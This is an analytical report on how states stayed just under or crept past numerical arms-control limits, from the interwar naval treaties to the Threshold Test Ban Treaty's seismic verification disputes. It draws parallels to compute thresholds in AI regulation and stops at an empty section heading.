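# Staying Just Under Limits and Breaching Them in Small Steps: Arms Control Thresholds and AI Triggers

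## What it means to stay under a limit or breach it in small steps

Arms control agreements restrict the weapons that states may build, keep or test. Many set numerical limits, such as tons of displacement for a warship, kilotons for a nuclear test or kilograms of enriched uranium. Governments have begun to regulate artificial intelligence in a similar way. The United States controls the export of AI chips partly by their measured performance, and the European Union places extra duties on providers of AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would also set numerical caps.

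Negotiators like numerical limits because each side knows in advance what it may do, and an inspector with a good instrument can tell whether the other side has complied. But a party that resents the limit also knows exactly where it is. That party can use threshold-hugging, which means deliberately staying just inside a limit while keeping as much of the restricted capability as possible. Or it can use salami tactics, which means gaining something in repeated small steps, each too small to provoke the response that the whole gain would provoke.

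Threshold-hugging is usually lawful. A state that builds a 9,990-ton cruiser under a 10,000-ton limit has kept the treaty, whatever its intent. Some agreements also forbid circumvention, and treaty law requires states to carry out their obligations in good faith, but a state that stays within the limit has a strong defence against a complaint on either ground. With salami tactics against a treaty limit, every step past the limit is a breach. The state keeps each breach small so that the other parties will think a response disproportionate.

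When a party stays just under a limit, the others have no violation to complain about and can only try to renegotiate the limit or add another one. If it instead commits a series of small breaches, the others have a legitimate grievance each time and must decide whether to act on it.

The nuclear threshold state is a current example of lawful hugging. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids its non-nuclear members from making or acquiring nuclear weapons, but lets them enrich uranium and separate plutonium under inspection. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, define a threshold state as one that could acquire at least one nuclear explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to do so. A state pursuing this strategy assumes it can get that far without unequivocally breaking the NPT. They distinguish this from nuclear latency, in which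 a country gains similar capability as a by-product of a civilian programme, without planning to build a weapon. Japan, which has been able to reprocess plutonium since the 1970s, could probably build a weapon within months, but there is little public evidence that it intends to. Whether a state is hugging the limit therefore depends partly on its intention, which outsiders find hard to establish. Levite and Dalton consider a ban on threshold status politically, legally and technically infeasible, and would rather impose heavier transparency obligations on states that approach it.

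When there are many cases, staying just under a limit can show up in the statistics. Without a limit, ship sizes or chip performance would normally be spread fairly smoothly across a range. Bunching is an unusual concentration of cases just inside a limit, often with few cases just beyond it, and it suggests that designers were aiming to stay within the limit.

### Limits, triggers and declarations

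A bright-line limit is worded so exactly, usually as a number, that applying it requires a measurement and almost no judgement. For example, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 forbids underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. A discretionary standard uses a term such as "significant" or "material", and someone must judge case by case whether it applies. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, for instance, a "material breach" by one party can entitle another to suspend or end a treaty. One form of material breach is the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose, and lawyers can argue at length over which provisions are essential.

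A trigger is the event or finding that releases the other side from its commitment or starts a penalty. A declaration of breach is a formal statement by a party or body that someone has broken a commitment. The breach may have happened years earlier, and many breaches never lead to a declaration.

Drafters can combine an exact limit with a trigger that depends on judgement. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set numerical limits on uranium enrichment, but a party to the deal had to complain of "significant non-performance" to trigger snapback. This procedure, set out in Security Council resolution 2231, restored UN sanctions on Iran unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

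AI laws usually set their thresholds in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Regulators use this measure because developers can estimate it before training starts and because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable.

### How small steps wear down a commitment

The standard account of salami tactics comes from "The Art of Commitment", a chapter in the American economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Schelling describes a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in. When nobody objects, he stands up, pointing out that no more of him is wet than before. He wades about at the same depth, then goes a little deeper, arguing that his depth averages out. Soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

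Schelling explains that nobody can define a commitment in every detail, and that enforcing one has drawbacks even when the violation is plain. No government goes to war the first time a few drunken foreign soldiers wander across its border. So a commitment does not operate below some level of trespass, and usually neither side knows exactly where that level is. A challenger can find out by probing, for example by stopping a convoy or flying over a border. If it meets resistance, it calls the incident an accident. Otherwise it does the same again on a larger scale and treats the earlier incident as a precedent. If there is no sharp line between minor and major trespasses, the challenger can escalate gradually without ever presenting the sudden challenge that would bring the promised response.

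Exact drafting therefore won't solve the problem. A treaty with a numerical limit has both a written limit, which everybody knows, and an unwritten level at which the other parties will actually act. Making the written number more precise does not determine that level. A party using salami tactics exceeds the written limit in small steps while staying below the unwritten one.

Slantchev's lecture notes on credible commitments give an illustration set in Cold War Berlin. Clashes break out on the border, and the Soviet side blames imperialist provocation and sends in a division to keep things calm. It then closes the corridor to West Berlin and calls this an exercise of sovereignty. The East Germans offer to supply the city themselves. At every stage the West has to decide whether this is an invasion, and has a plausible reason to say no. An American threat to respond to an invasion is of little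 use if no single step clearly counts as one.

Schelling did not think the method always worked. The Soviet Union went step by step in Cuba until it met a response in 1962, and he suspected that the Korean War had begun as an incident meant to stay below the American threshold. Uncertainty about which step will bring a response can also frighten the challenger. A country with a reputation for sometimes reacting when it need not makes loopholes less inviting, much as an occasional booby trap can partly substitute for a tripwire. This is an early argument for some discretion in enforcement. But Schelling offered it as a second best for cases where a clear and fully reliable tripwire was unavailable, and he supported it with anecdotes rather than systematic comparison.

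### When small steps pay

Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, turned Schelling's sketch into a model. He defines salami tactics as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to gain influence at an adversary's expense in a competitive arena without provoking major retaliation. A fait accompli is a change that one side makes without the other's consent, so the side that was defending the old arrangement must either accept the new one or start a confrontation to undo it. Some faits accomplis happen all at once. Jackson (2016), in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, contrasts salami tactics with Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956, which took a single step.

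Maass derives five conditions under which a state is most likely to choose small steps:

- retaliation would cost the rival a great deal;
- the rival is unlikely to be able to reverse the step;
- the step itself is cheap;
- the rival has little fear of further steps;
- the state expects further gains to follow.

Maass's main historical case is the American acquisition of Florida from Spain. The United States annexed the district around Baton Rouge in 1810 and took Mobile in 1813, and in 1818 General Andrew Jackson seized almost every remaining Spanish fort. Spain ceded the territory in 1819. Its empire was collapsing elsewhere, and it could neither sustain a war nor restore its authority after local rebels and frontier militias had broken it down. The operations required little of Washington. President Madison calmed Spanish fears by blaming private adventurers for the intrusions, although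 American ambitions already extended beyond Florida. All five conditions were present, but Maass chose cases that fitted the model's assumptions, so they illustrate the model more than they test it.

The model also covers a state that expects punishment but acts anyway because the gain is large and unlikely to be reversed. In Maass's reading, Russia did this in Ukraine in 2014, when sanctions were nearly certain.

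A sensible defender may let each small step pass because responding would do more harm to the defender than the step does. Suppose a response does the defender 10 units of harm, counting money, risk and diplomatic trouble, and each step by the challenger does 3. No single step is worth answering, but four steps together do 12 units of harm, which is more than the response would have done.

If the steps cannot be undone, the defender should not respond at the fourth step just because its losses have reached 12. A response will not recover any of that loss, so the defender should respond only if doing so prevents further steps worth more than 10 in total, which here means at least four more.

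The defender does not know how many more steps there will be. Suppose it puts the probability at *p* that the challenger intends six further steps, worth 18 in total, and otherwise expects the challenger to stop. Responding is then worthwhile only if 18*p* is greater than 10, or *p* is above about 56 per cent. A challenger that can keep that estimate at 50 per cent gets no response, and it can try to do the same after the next step. Small steps succeed by hiding that more will follow, which is why Maass's fourth condition, the rival's low fear of future steps, matters so much, and why states that use the method insist each time that they have no further ambitions.

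Timing makes the defender's problem worse, because evidence of a pattern builds up as the value of acting on it falls. Suppose the challenger has planned exactly six steps. A response after the first step would save 15 by preventing the other five, and a response after the second would save 12. Either would be worthwhile, but the defender would have hardly any evidence of a pattern by then. After the third step, a response would save only 9, which is too little to justify it.

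One remedy is cumulative counting, which means judging a series of small steps by their sum. The arithmetic supports it in two situations. Past steps may be good evidence about future ones, in which case a long series should raise *p*. Or the response may force the challenger to give back what it took, in which case the 12 can be recovered and four steps do justify giving up 10 to respond. A state can ship surplus uranium abroad, for instance, but its engineers cannot unlearn what an experiment taught them. However, if the defender announces that it will respond once the total passes 10, the challenger can take three steps and stop at 9, which turns salami tactics into threshold-hugging at a higher level than the original limit.

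The example leaves out reputation. A defender who responds may also discourage other challengers, and that benefit should be counted along with the losses the response prevents in this case.

### Why some lines hold better than others

If the danger lies in steps that look minor, it helps to have a line that nobody can cross by a little. Schelling discussed this in a later chapter of the same book, which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* excerpts. "No nuclears" is a simple rule for a limited war, while "some nuclears" invites argument about why ten weapons are allowed but not eleven or a hundred, or how near to a village they can be used if the only permitted targets are troops in the field. Once a government has accepted nuclear weapons for one unique target, a second target will look almost as compelling. All-or-none distinctions are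 simpler than differences of degree, and Schelling counted national boundaries and rivers among the places where people naturally expect each other to stop.

Going above a limit of zero is a change that people would see as important, but crossing another number does not seem important merely because the number is exact. The difference between 149 and 151 kilotons is clear on paper, but no one would think the world had changed if a test came out at 151.

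Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, developed a broader theory of red lines, which are limits that a state announces for another's conduct and backs with a threat. He argues that a crisis is largely a contest in which one side looks for ways to advance without crossing the line, and that a line is especially vulnerable when it is arbitrary, imprecise, unverifiable or incomplete. The history of nuclear proliferation has examples of all four weaknesses.

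A limit is arbitrary when nothing distinguishes it from nearby values. In 1984 President Reagan asked Pakistan not to enrich uranium above 5 per cent, though nothing in physics or custom set 5 apart from 4 or 6. By 1986 American officials believed that Pakistan had exceeded the limit, but American aid continued until 1990.

When a limit is imprecise, the parties can disagree about which acts breach it. Israel promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In talks with American officials in 1968, its ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, argued that a weapon nobody had tested or publicly revealed had not been introduced, while the Americans thought that possessing one counted as introducing it.

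A line is unverifiable if the other side may not see it being crossed. Washington could, for example, have told Iran that it would use force only if Iran began to build a warhead. In *A Redline for Iran?*, Brewer and Miller (2021) estimated that Iran would need a year or two to turn enriched uranium into a weapon that a missile could carry. They pointed out that inspectors do not track that work, so it would be much harder to detect and stop than enrichment.

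A state can respect an incomplete limit and still do much of what the limit was meant to prevent. In 1977, after satellites spotted a test site in the Kalahari desert, the United States and other governments pressed South Africa not to carry out a nuclear test. South Africa held no announced test but still built six bombs.

A bright-line limit removes imprecision and, with good instruments, most of the difficulty of verification. But a number on a continuous scale is still nearly always arbitrary, which leaves room to breach it in small steps. The limit is often incomplete too, because it measures only one of a capability's several ingredients, and that leaves room to build up the capability while staying just under it.

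The evidence for the theory comes mostly from territory. Altman studied the Berlin blockade and the Cuban missile crisis and collected data on every land grab since 1918. Two-thirds of the grabs targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous stretch of border or an island awkwardly placed between two states, and these were better at making a gain without starting a war. That supports the claim that challengers look for weak lines. It is weaker evidence about salami tactics, because there have been only a handful of long sequences of seizures by one state against another since 1918, among them Germany's in the 1930s and those in the Spratly Islands. Treaty limits also differ from borders because the party under the limit has agreed to it and usually gets something in return that it could lose.

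A sharp line may also seem to allow anything short of it. Herzog (2012) wrote *Beyond the Red Line* shortly after Israel's prime minister had publicly drawn a red line for Iran's nuclear programme. Herzog warned that an opponent may infer that it is "permitted" to advance as far as the line, and that the opponent still decides when to go further. However, a state that stops just short of a limit might have gone much further without one. A cluster of cruisers at 9,990 tons may show either that states evaded the spirit of the limit or that the limit held.

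A limit can be precise even if the penalty for breaching it is not. In September 1962 President Kennedy made it fairly clear that the Soviet Union must not place certain things in Cuba, including offensive ground-to-ground missiles, but said only that otherwise "the gravest issues would arise". An agreement can likewise set a numerical limit and let a government or a council decide when a breach is serious enough to act on. The enforcer can then respond to a pattern of small steps that no single measurement would reveal. But this discretion also gives a reluctant enforcer an excuse to decide, each time, that the latest step is not serious.

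This report therefore uses the historical and current cases to examine two questions. The first is whether sharp limits encourage parties to stay just under them, or to cross them in small steps, more than vaguer rules would. The second is whether, when parties do this, leaving the declaration of breach to someone's judgement works better than a fixed trigger.

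## Warships built to the naval treaty limits, 1922 to 1938

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington to end a race to build battleships. The official British text, the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), limits each navy's total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons.

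The treaty let a navy build any number of cruisers, as long as each displaced no more than 10,000 tons and carried guns no larger than 8 inches in calibre. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, attributes the lack of an overall limit to a dispute so heated that the delegates gave up on setting a total for smaller ships. They based the limit for each ship on Britain's existing Hawkins class.

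The treaty also defined an aircraft carrier as a warship of more than 10,000 tons designed specifically and exclusively to carry aircraft. Japan was allowed 81,000 tons of carriers, and ships under 10,000 tons that carried aircraft did not count toward that total.

Tonnage meant standard displacement, the weight of a ship complete, fully manned and ready for sea, with its ammunition, stores, provisions and drinking water, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. The limits therefore did not penalize a navy whose ships needed large fuel tanks to cross oceans. But ships did not go to sea in this condition, so a foreign observer who saw how deep a cruiser sat in the water also had to know how much fuel it had aboard to estimate its standard displacement. The treaty provided for no inspections. Each government calculated its own figures and did not have to report them for its cruisers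 until 1930.

### Ten thousand tons as a target

Most cruisers of the First World War displaced between 3,500 and 7,500 tons. After 1922 all five navies began building cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, which became known as treaty cruisers.

The bunching is visible in the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which put the first limits on total cruiser tonnage. According to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the United States could have eighteen 8-inch cruisers totalling 180,000 tons, or exactly 10,000 each. Britain's fifteen averaged just under 9,800 tons. Japan's twelve averaged about 9,000 because four were smaller, earlier ships.

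The table compares what governments declared with what the ships displaced, in tons of 2,240 pounds.

| Country | Class | Declared standard tonnage | Actual standard tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Pensacola | 10,000 | 9,100 |
| Britain | Kent | just under 10,000 | about 10,600 after refits in the late 1930s |
| France | Duquesne | 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Italy | Zara | 10,000 | 11,683 (*Gorizia*) |
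| Japan | Takao | about 9,800 | over 11,000 |
| Germany | Admiral Hipper | 10,000 | about 14,000 |

The figure for the *Gorizia* comes from Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia*. The Japanese row is the least certain. In *Takao class cruisers*, a post on a forum for warship modellers, crzyhawk notes that one standard reference book lists the class at about 9,800 tons while another gives more than 14,000 on trial. The trial figure included much of the ship's fuel, which treaty tonnage left out, so the true standard displacement lay between the two.

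Designing to the treaty's tonnage limit distorted the ships. American designers were so anxious to save weight that the Pensacola class was 900 tons under the limit, and that tonnage could have gone into armour. France's first two treaty cruisers were virtually unprotected, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, and the next had only a narrow 50 mm belt over its machinery. In 1931 London's *Daily Telegraph* reported that Britain would build no more treaty cruisers, in an article preserved in Papers Past's *Royal Navy Cruisers*. It called them a "hybrid type born of political expediency" and compared them to the early battlecruisers, three of which had blown up at Jutland.

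Navies built cruisers to the maximum size partly because the treaty limited the tonnage of each cruiser but not the total. A navy that chose a 7,000-ton cruiser saved money but did not earn the right to an extra ship. After the 1930 treaty limited total tonnage as well, Britain, which wanted many ships to patrol its trade routes, built the Arethusa class at a little over 5,000 tons each. American export limits on AI chips later took the same form as the original treaty, restricting each chip but not the total, and this led to chips designed to fall under the limits.

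Limits on total tonnage still did not stop countries from designing ships right at the treaty thresholds. The London Treaty divided cruisers into those with guns above 6.1 inches and those with guns of 6.1 inches or less. Japan had used up its allowance of the heavier kind, so it designed the Mogami class with fifteen guns of exactly 6.1 inches. It replaced them with 8-inch guns after the treaties expired.

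### The *Ryujo* and the *Tomozuru*

Japan laid down the *Ryujo* in November 1929 as an aircraft carrier of about 7,900 tons, small enough to fall outside the Washington Treaty's definition of a carrier. To save weight, the designers gave it a light hull with almost no armour and a single hangar. During construction the navy doubled the ship's planned capacity to 48 aircraft, so the builders had to put a second hangar on top of the first. The finished ship was tall, narrow and barely stable in rough seas.

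The legal advantage lasted five months, until the London Treaty of April 1930 removed the minimum tonnage from the definition of a carrier. The new definition covered any surface warship designed exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". The *Ryujo* now counted towards Japan's 81,000-ton carrier limit, and Japan completed no other carrier of the type. The negotiators also saw that navies might put flight decks on cruisers instead, so they allowed landing decks on no more than a quarter of each navy's cruiser tonnage.

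The London Treaty limited Japan to 105,500 tons of destroyers but exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less from all limits, whatever their speed or armament. A ship between 600 and 2,000 tons was exempt only if it had no torpedo tubes, was designed for no more than 20 knots, carried no gun above 6.1 inches and had no more than four guns above 3 inches. These conditions made it hard to pass off a destroyer as an exempt ship.

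Japan's navy planned twenty ships to stay under that limit and ordered four of them in 1931. It called them torpedo boats so that nobody would class them as destroyers. Each Chidori-class ship had a standard displacement of 535 tons but carried three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes, about half the armament of a large destroyer. The weapons made up more than a fifth of the ship's weight. On trials the first ship was about 90 tons overweight and its centre of gravity was too high, so the builders added bulges to the hulls to steady them.

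The *Tomozuru*, the third of the class, capsized in a storm on 12 March 1934 while returning from a night torpedo exercise, sixteen days after its completion. Of its 113 crew, 100 died. The ship needed the weight of fuel and water low in its hull to stay upright, although treaty tonnage did not count fuel. When it capsized, it had a full load of ammunition but little fuel or water.

The navy then checked the stability of its whole fleet and found faults in the *Ryujo*, the Mogami cruisers, three classes of destroyers and many smaller vessels. It rebuilt the torpedo boats with smaller guns, half the torpedo tubes and extra ballast, which cut their speed from 30 knots to 28 and nearly halved their range. It cancelled the remaining sixteen boats and ordered a new class of 840 tons, too large for the exemption. Repairs and strengthening brought the *Ryujo* to about 10,400 tons by 1936, which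 would have made it a carrier even under the old definition.

The limits constrained Japan, because a navy free to build 840-ton torpedo boats from the start would not have put destroyer guns on 535-ton ships. But the ships capsized because of Japan's design choices rather than the treaty; other navies accepted fewer weapons under the same limits. Japan's naval staff wanted ships that could beat larger numbers of American ones, and its designers gave up safety margins to build them.

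### Ships secretly over the limit

The *Ryujo* and the Chidori class lawfully exploited a definition, but Italy's Zara class breached the limit. Its designers could not fit good armour, speed and 8-inch guns into 10,000 tons, so they exceeded the limit while Italy declared that it had complied. Japan did the same with its larger cruisers. It also declared the Mogami class at 8,500 tons, which was so low for the ships' armament that Britain's chief naval designer reportedly said the Japanese were either building in cardboard or lying.

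Germany was not a party to the Washington Treaty, but it accepted limits on the size of its ships in agreements with Britain in 1935 and 1937. It declared the Admiral Hipper class at 10,000 tons when the ships displaced about 14,000, and the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 when it displaced about 41,700.

Other cases fell in between. The United States converted two unfinished battlecruisers, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, into carriers under a clause that allowed 33,000 tons each. The finished ships displaced about 36,000 tons. American officials justified the difference by a separate clause, which let navies add up to 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack when reconstructing existing ships. The two carriers' official displacement remained 33,000 tons.

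Other governments suspected cheating and sometimes had good evidence. In 1936 the *Gorizia* put into Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion, and British dockyard staff could see that it was well over 10,000 tons. Britain made no public accusation. According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, accusing another power of cheating had diplomatic consequences far beyond naval matters, so a government needed solid proof, which it usually lacked. Britain was also trying to keep Italy from siding with Germany, and an extra 1,700 tons on an Italian cruiser mattered little by comparison. This breach fell below Schelling's unwritten level of response, although the steps were secret and were not a campaign of probing.

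### The escalator clauses

Because other navies' plans were uncertain, the negotiators of the London Treaty of 1930 included an escalator clause. It let Britain, the United States or Japan exceed its limits if it judged that its security was "materially affected" by shipbuilding by a power outside the three-way limits. The party had to notify the other two of the increase it needed and give its reasons, and they could then make proportionate increases. The earlier Washington Treaty had offered only a conference to a party that thought changed circumstances had affected its security.

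In July 1936, Britain responded to German rearmament by using this clause to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers it was due to scrap. Japan replied with what Time called a stiff diplomatic note.

A second London treaty, signed in March 1936 by Britain, France and the United States, dropped the limits on total tonnage but kept those on individual ships. Japan had walked out of the talks. The text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* contains three different ways out:

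- **An automatic change.** Battleship guns could not exceed 14 inches, but the limit would become 16 inches if any of the Washington powers had failed to accept 14 by 1 April 1937. Japan did not accept, and the limit rose without anyone having to judge its intentions.
- **Article 25.** If a non-party authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits, each party could exceed them as far as it considered necessary. It had to notify the others, consult them and wait three months.
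- **Article 26.** If any other change of circumstances affected its security, in its own opinion, a party could depart from its announced building programme for the year.

Article 25 thus combined a factual trigger with a discretionary response. The difficulty in 1938 was that nobody could prove the fact.

On 7 February 1938 the Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, told the House of Commons of "persistent and cumulative reports" that Japan was building or planning ships above the limits (Hansard, *HC Deb 07 February 1938 vol 331 cc646-8*, 1938). Two days earlier, Britain, France and the United States had told Tokyo that they would resume their freedom of action unless it gave explicit assurances that the reports were unfounded. Japan refused on 12 February, arguing that exchanging information would not contribute to fair disarmament without limits on the total size of fleets (reply reproduced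 on ibiblio).

The three governments then had to decide whether a refusal to answer was enough. Johnson, the American chargé in London, reported to Washington in *500.A15A5 Construction/124* that a French diplomat had told a meeting there that France could not establish with certainty that Japan was building such ships. In *500.A15A5 Construction/127*, the American Secretary of State, Cordell Hull (1938), agreed on 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence" and thought Article 25 open to serious objection. He believed that Japan's secrecy itself affected American security, and preferred Article 26. But that article mentioned only building programmes, so the Americans would have had to read it as also covering the size of ships and guns.

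A few days later the Americans gave way on procedure. In a further telegram, *500.A15A5 Construction/133*, Hull suggested wording under which Japan's refusal left the parties "no alternative" but to accept the reports. The British used much the same reasoning in their note. Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, a newspaper report from April 1938, summarised both governments' notes and added that France would not exceed 35,000 tons unless another European power did. It also gave the explanation current in Tokyo, that a weaker navy needed secrecy.

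Consultation limited the exception. Washington had wanted no upper limit, while the French feared that this would set off building on the Continent, according to the US State Department's *500.A15A5 Construction/154*. On 30 June the three powers agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons. The First Lord of the Admiralty told the Commons that this was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure they could agree on, and that Britain would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 30 June 1938 vol 337 cc2130-2* (1938). Germany signed a similar protocol the same day, and Italy joined the main one in December, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

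The judgement about Japan was correct, since Japan had laid down the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937. But the three governments had badly underestimated the threat when they set the new limit. The reports had put the new Japanese ships at 43,000 or 46,000 tons, and the *Yamato* displaced more than 60,000. A rule requiring proof would have held the three governments to 35,000 tons for longer, because Japan controlled the evidence.

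Discretion also had a drawback. The higher limit covered the *Bismarck* and Italy's new battleships, which were already secretly above 35,000 tons. Article 25 applied only to ships built by countries outside the treaty, so it gave the parties no special procedure for dealing with a government that had accepted the limits but was cheating.

### Whether the treaties only redirected the race

A common criticism is that the treaties moved competition from battleships to whatever they left unrestricted. Pen & Sword's *Warships After London* (2020), a history of the five fleets from 1930 to 1936, notes that the Washington Treaty capped capital ships and carriers but failed to restrain auxiliary vessels and submarines in the same way. The cruisers and torpedo boats support this criticism. So do several Second World War carriers that were converted from battleship and battlecruiser hulls. The US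 Navy describes these conversions as perhaps an unintended consequence of the scrapping rules.

The 8-inch cruisers allowed by the London Treaty, however, came to little more than a quarter of the capital ship tonnage to be scrapped under the Washington Treaty. *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*, a briefing by the naval wargame publisher Admiralty Trilogy, puts the tonnage to be scrapped at more than 1.6 million, while the cruiser allowances for Britain, the United States and Japan totaled 435,200 tons. Some of those cruisers would have been built without any treaty. With a few exceptions, the Washington Treaty also barred the parties from laying down capital ships for ten years, and the London Treaty extended the pause to the end of 1936 and removed nine more ships from the fighting fleets.

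The saving was less than the full 1.6 million tons, because many of the ships were nearly twenty years old and due for replacement. But the list also included thirteen unfinished American ships and six Japanese ones, and Japan gave up eight more that it had planned. Congress might well have refused to pay for the whole American programme. Even so, the governments avoided finishing most of these ships and then building larger ones to match them. The limits ended because Japan failed to win equality with the two largest navies and gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Treaty.

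## Cold War limits that could not be measured exactly

In 1938 Britain, France and the United States had to judge Japan's battleships from unconfirmed reports and Japan's refusal to answer. By the 1970s American instruments could record Soviet nuclear explosions and missile flights from thousands of kilometres away, and the two countries relied on such instruments when they agreed to limit both. But the measurements were not precise enough to check the limits exactly, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of breaches that might have been errors in the data.

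### The 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT and more than ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, but both governments said they would observe the limit from March 1976.

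The limit did not stop either side from developing larger warheads. A thermonuclear weapon uses a small nuclear explosive, the primary, to ignite a larger one, the secondary. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, inferred that primaries yielded at most about 30 kilotons. They quoted an American defence official who said that designers could test the primary alone, or with an altered secondary, and be reasonably sure that the full weapon would work. Both countries could therefore test just under the limit and still do much of the weapons development it was meant to restrict.

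### From a seismic signal to a yield

Neither government let the other measure its tests on the spot, so each had to work from the vibrations that reached distant stations. The fastest of these are P waves, which travel deep through the Earth by compressing and stretching the rock. Seismologists turn a recording into a magnitude, *m*, with this formula:

*m* = log₁₀(*A*/*T*) + *B*

Here *A* is the size of the largest early wave in billionths of a metre, *T* is the time in seconds that one wave takes to pass, and *B* corrects for the distance to the explosion. Seismologists then average the results from many stations.

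To get from magnitude to yield, they need some explosions whose yields they already know. The United States had these mainly at its own test site in Nevada. For large explosions there, Evernden and Marsh give the following relation, with the yield *Y* in kilotons:

log₁₀ *Y* = 1.25*m* − 4.95

The magnitude scale is logarithmic, so a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in estimated yield. Each extra 0.1 of magnitude multiplies the estimate by about 1.33.

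The hot, possibly partly molten rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits them well. An explosion there registers a higher magnitude than an identical one in Nevada, so an analyst must subtract the difference before using the Nevada formula.

The largest Soviet tests after 1976 had magnitudes of about 6.2. The table shows the formula's results for a test of that magnitude with four different corrections. The US government kept its own formula secret, so its figures may have differed somewhat.

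| Correction subtracted | Estimated yield of a magnitude 6.2 test | Magnitude at which a Soviet test reaches 150 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 630 kilotons | 5.70 |
| 0.20 | 355 kilotons | 5.90 |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons | 6.05 |
| 0.45 | 173 kilotons | 6.15 |

The largest Soviet tests were estimated at more than twice the limit with a correction of 0.20, but about 15 per cent above it with a correction of 0.45.

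Seismologists could estimate the correction without visiting the Soviet site. An explosion also sends waves along the Earth's surface, and the hot rock deep under Nevada hardly affects these waves. Evernden and Marsh compared the two kinds of wave for 33 Soviet explosions. Without a correction, the P waves gave yields three to four times as high as the surface waves did. A correction of about 0.45 made the two estimates agree for Semipalatinsk. The travel times of P waves from distant events to a station at Semipalatinsk also pointed to 0.45.

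By the early 1970s, studies had shown an offset. The US government accepted this only in 1977, when it adopted a correction of 0.2, although Evernden and Marsh say the evidence already supported at least 0.40. The government raised the correction several times over the following decade as panels of seismologists kept recommending a larger one.

### The finding of "likely" violation

President Reagan's February 1985 directive, *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements*, judged that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit. It acknowledged "verification uncertainties" and ambiguities in the pattern of Soviet testing, but said that evidence from 1984 confirmed a finding the administration had made in January of that year. The administration repeated the charge in 1987.

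In May 1988, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment examined the charge in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*. The report identified two arguments behind the charge: several Soviet tests had much higher seismic magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons, and the largest Soviet magnitudes had risen about two years after the limit took effect.

The first argument depends on the correction. Even with 0.45, Evernden and Marsh put the five largest Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk at between 155 and 195 kilotons, averaging about 175. They did not conclude that the Soviet Union had cheated. They expected small errors in the formula or differences in the rock to explain the excess, and they saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 kilotons instead of the permitted 150. They also cited a former director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, who had written that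 its internal studies found no evidence of cheating. The lack of a motive is weak evidence by itself, because a government can exceed a limit out of carelessness or to see whether anyone objects. But other seismologists, using a correction of 0.35 and a different calibration, estimated that the six largest tests at the site averaged about 153 kilotons from P waves alone and 150 with surface waves included. Competent analysts could therefore place much the same explosions either at the limit or a sixth above it.

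The rise in magnitudes suggests a violation only if the Soviet Union had been testing at the full 150 kilotons from the start. The magnitudes of the largest tests rose from about 5.8 to 6.2. With a correction of 0.45, a magnitude of 5.8 corresponds to only about 55 kilotons, which would have left plenty of room to increase yields lawfully. The Office of Technology Assessment noted a similar pattern at the site in the two years before the treaty. It also reported a suggestion that the Soviet Union had moved its larger tests to Semipalatinsk from its Arctic site, Novaya Zemlya.

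The same method of estimation put about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the correction used, but it also put about as many American tests above it. We would expect this if both countries tested right up to the limit, because even an unbiased method will overestimate the yield of half of all 150-kiloton explosions.

American officials usually described their yield estimates as having a "factor of two" uncertainty, meaning that in 95 cases out of 100 the true yield lies between half and twice the estimate. The Office calculated that, with this uncertainty, a country that carried out 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons would have a 92 per cent chance of at least one being measured at 225 kilotons or more. When measurements are poor, a country that repeatedly tests close to a limit will almost certainly appear to breach it at times.

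The administration also argued from the number of suspected breaches. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive 260* said that the administration's reports, taken as a whole, gave a clear picture of a continuing pattern of Soviet violations across several agreements. This kind of cumulative counting can mislead when applied to nuclear tests, because the same geological factor could make every estimate too high, so that one mistake produces many apparent breaches.

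### Whether measurement error helps a cheat

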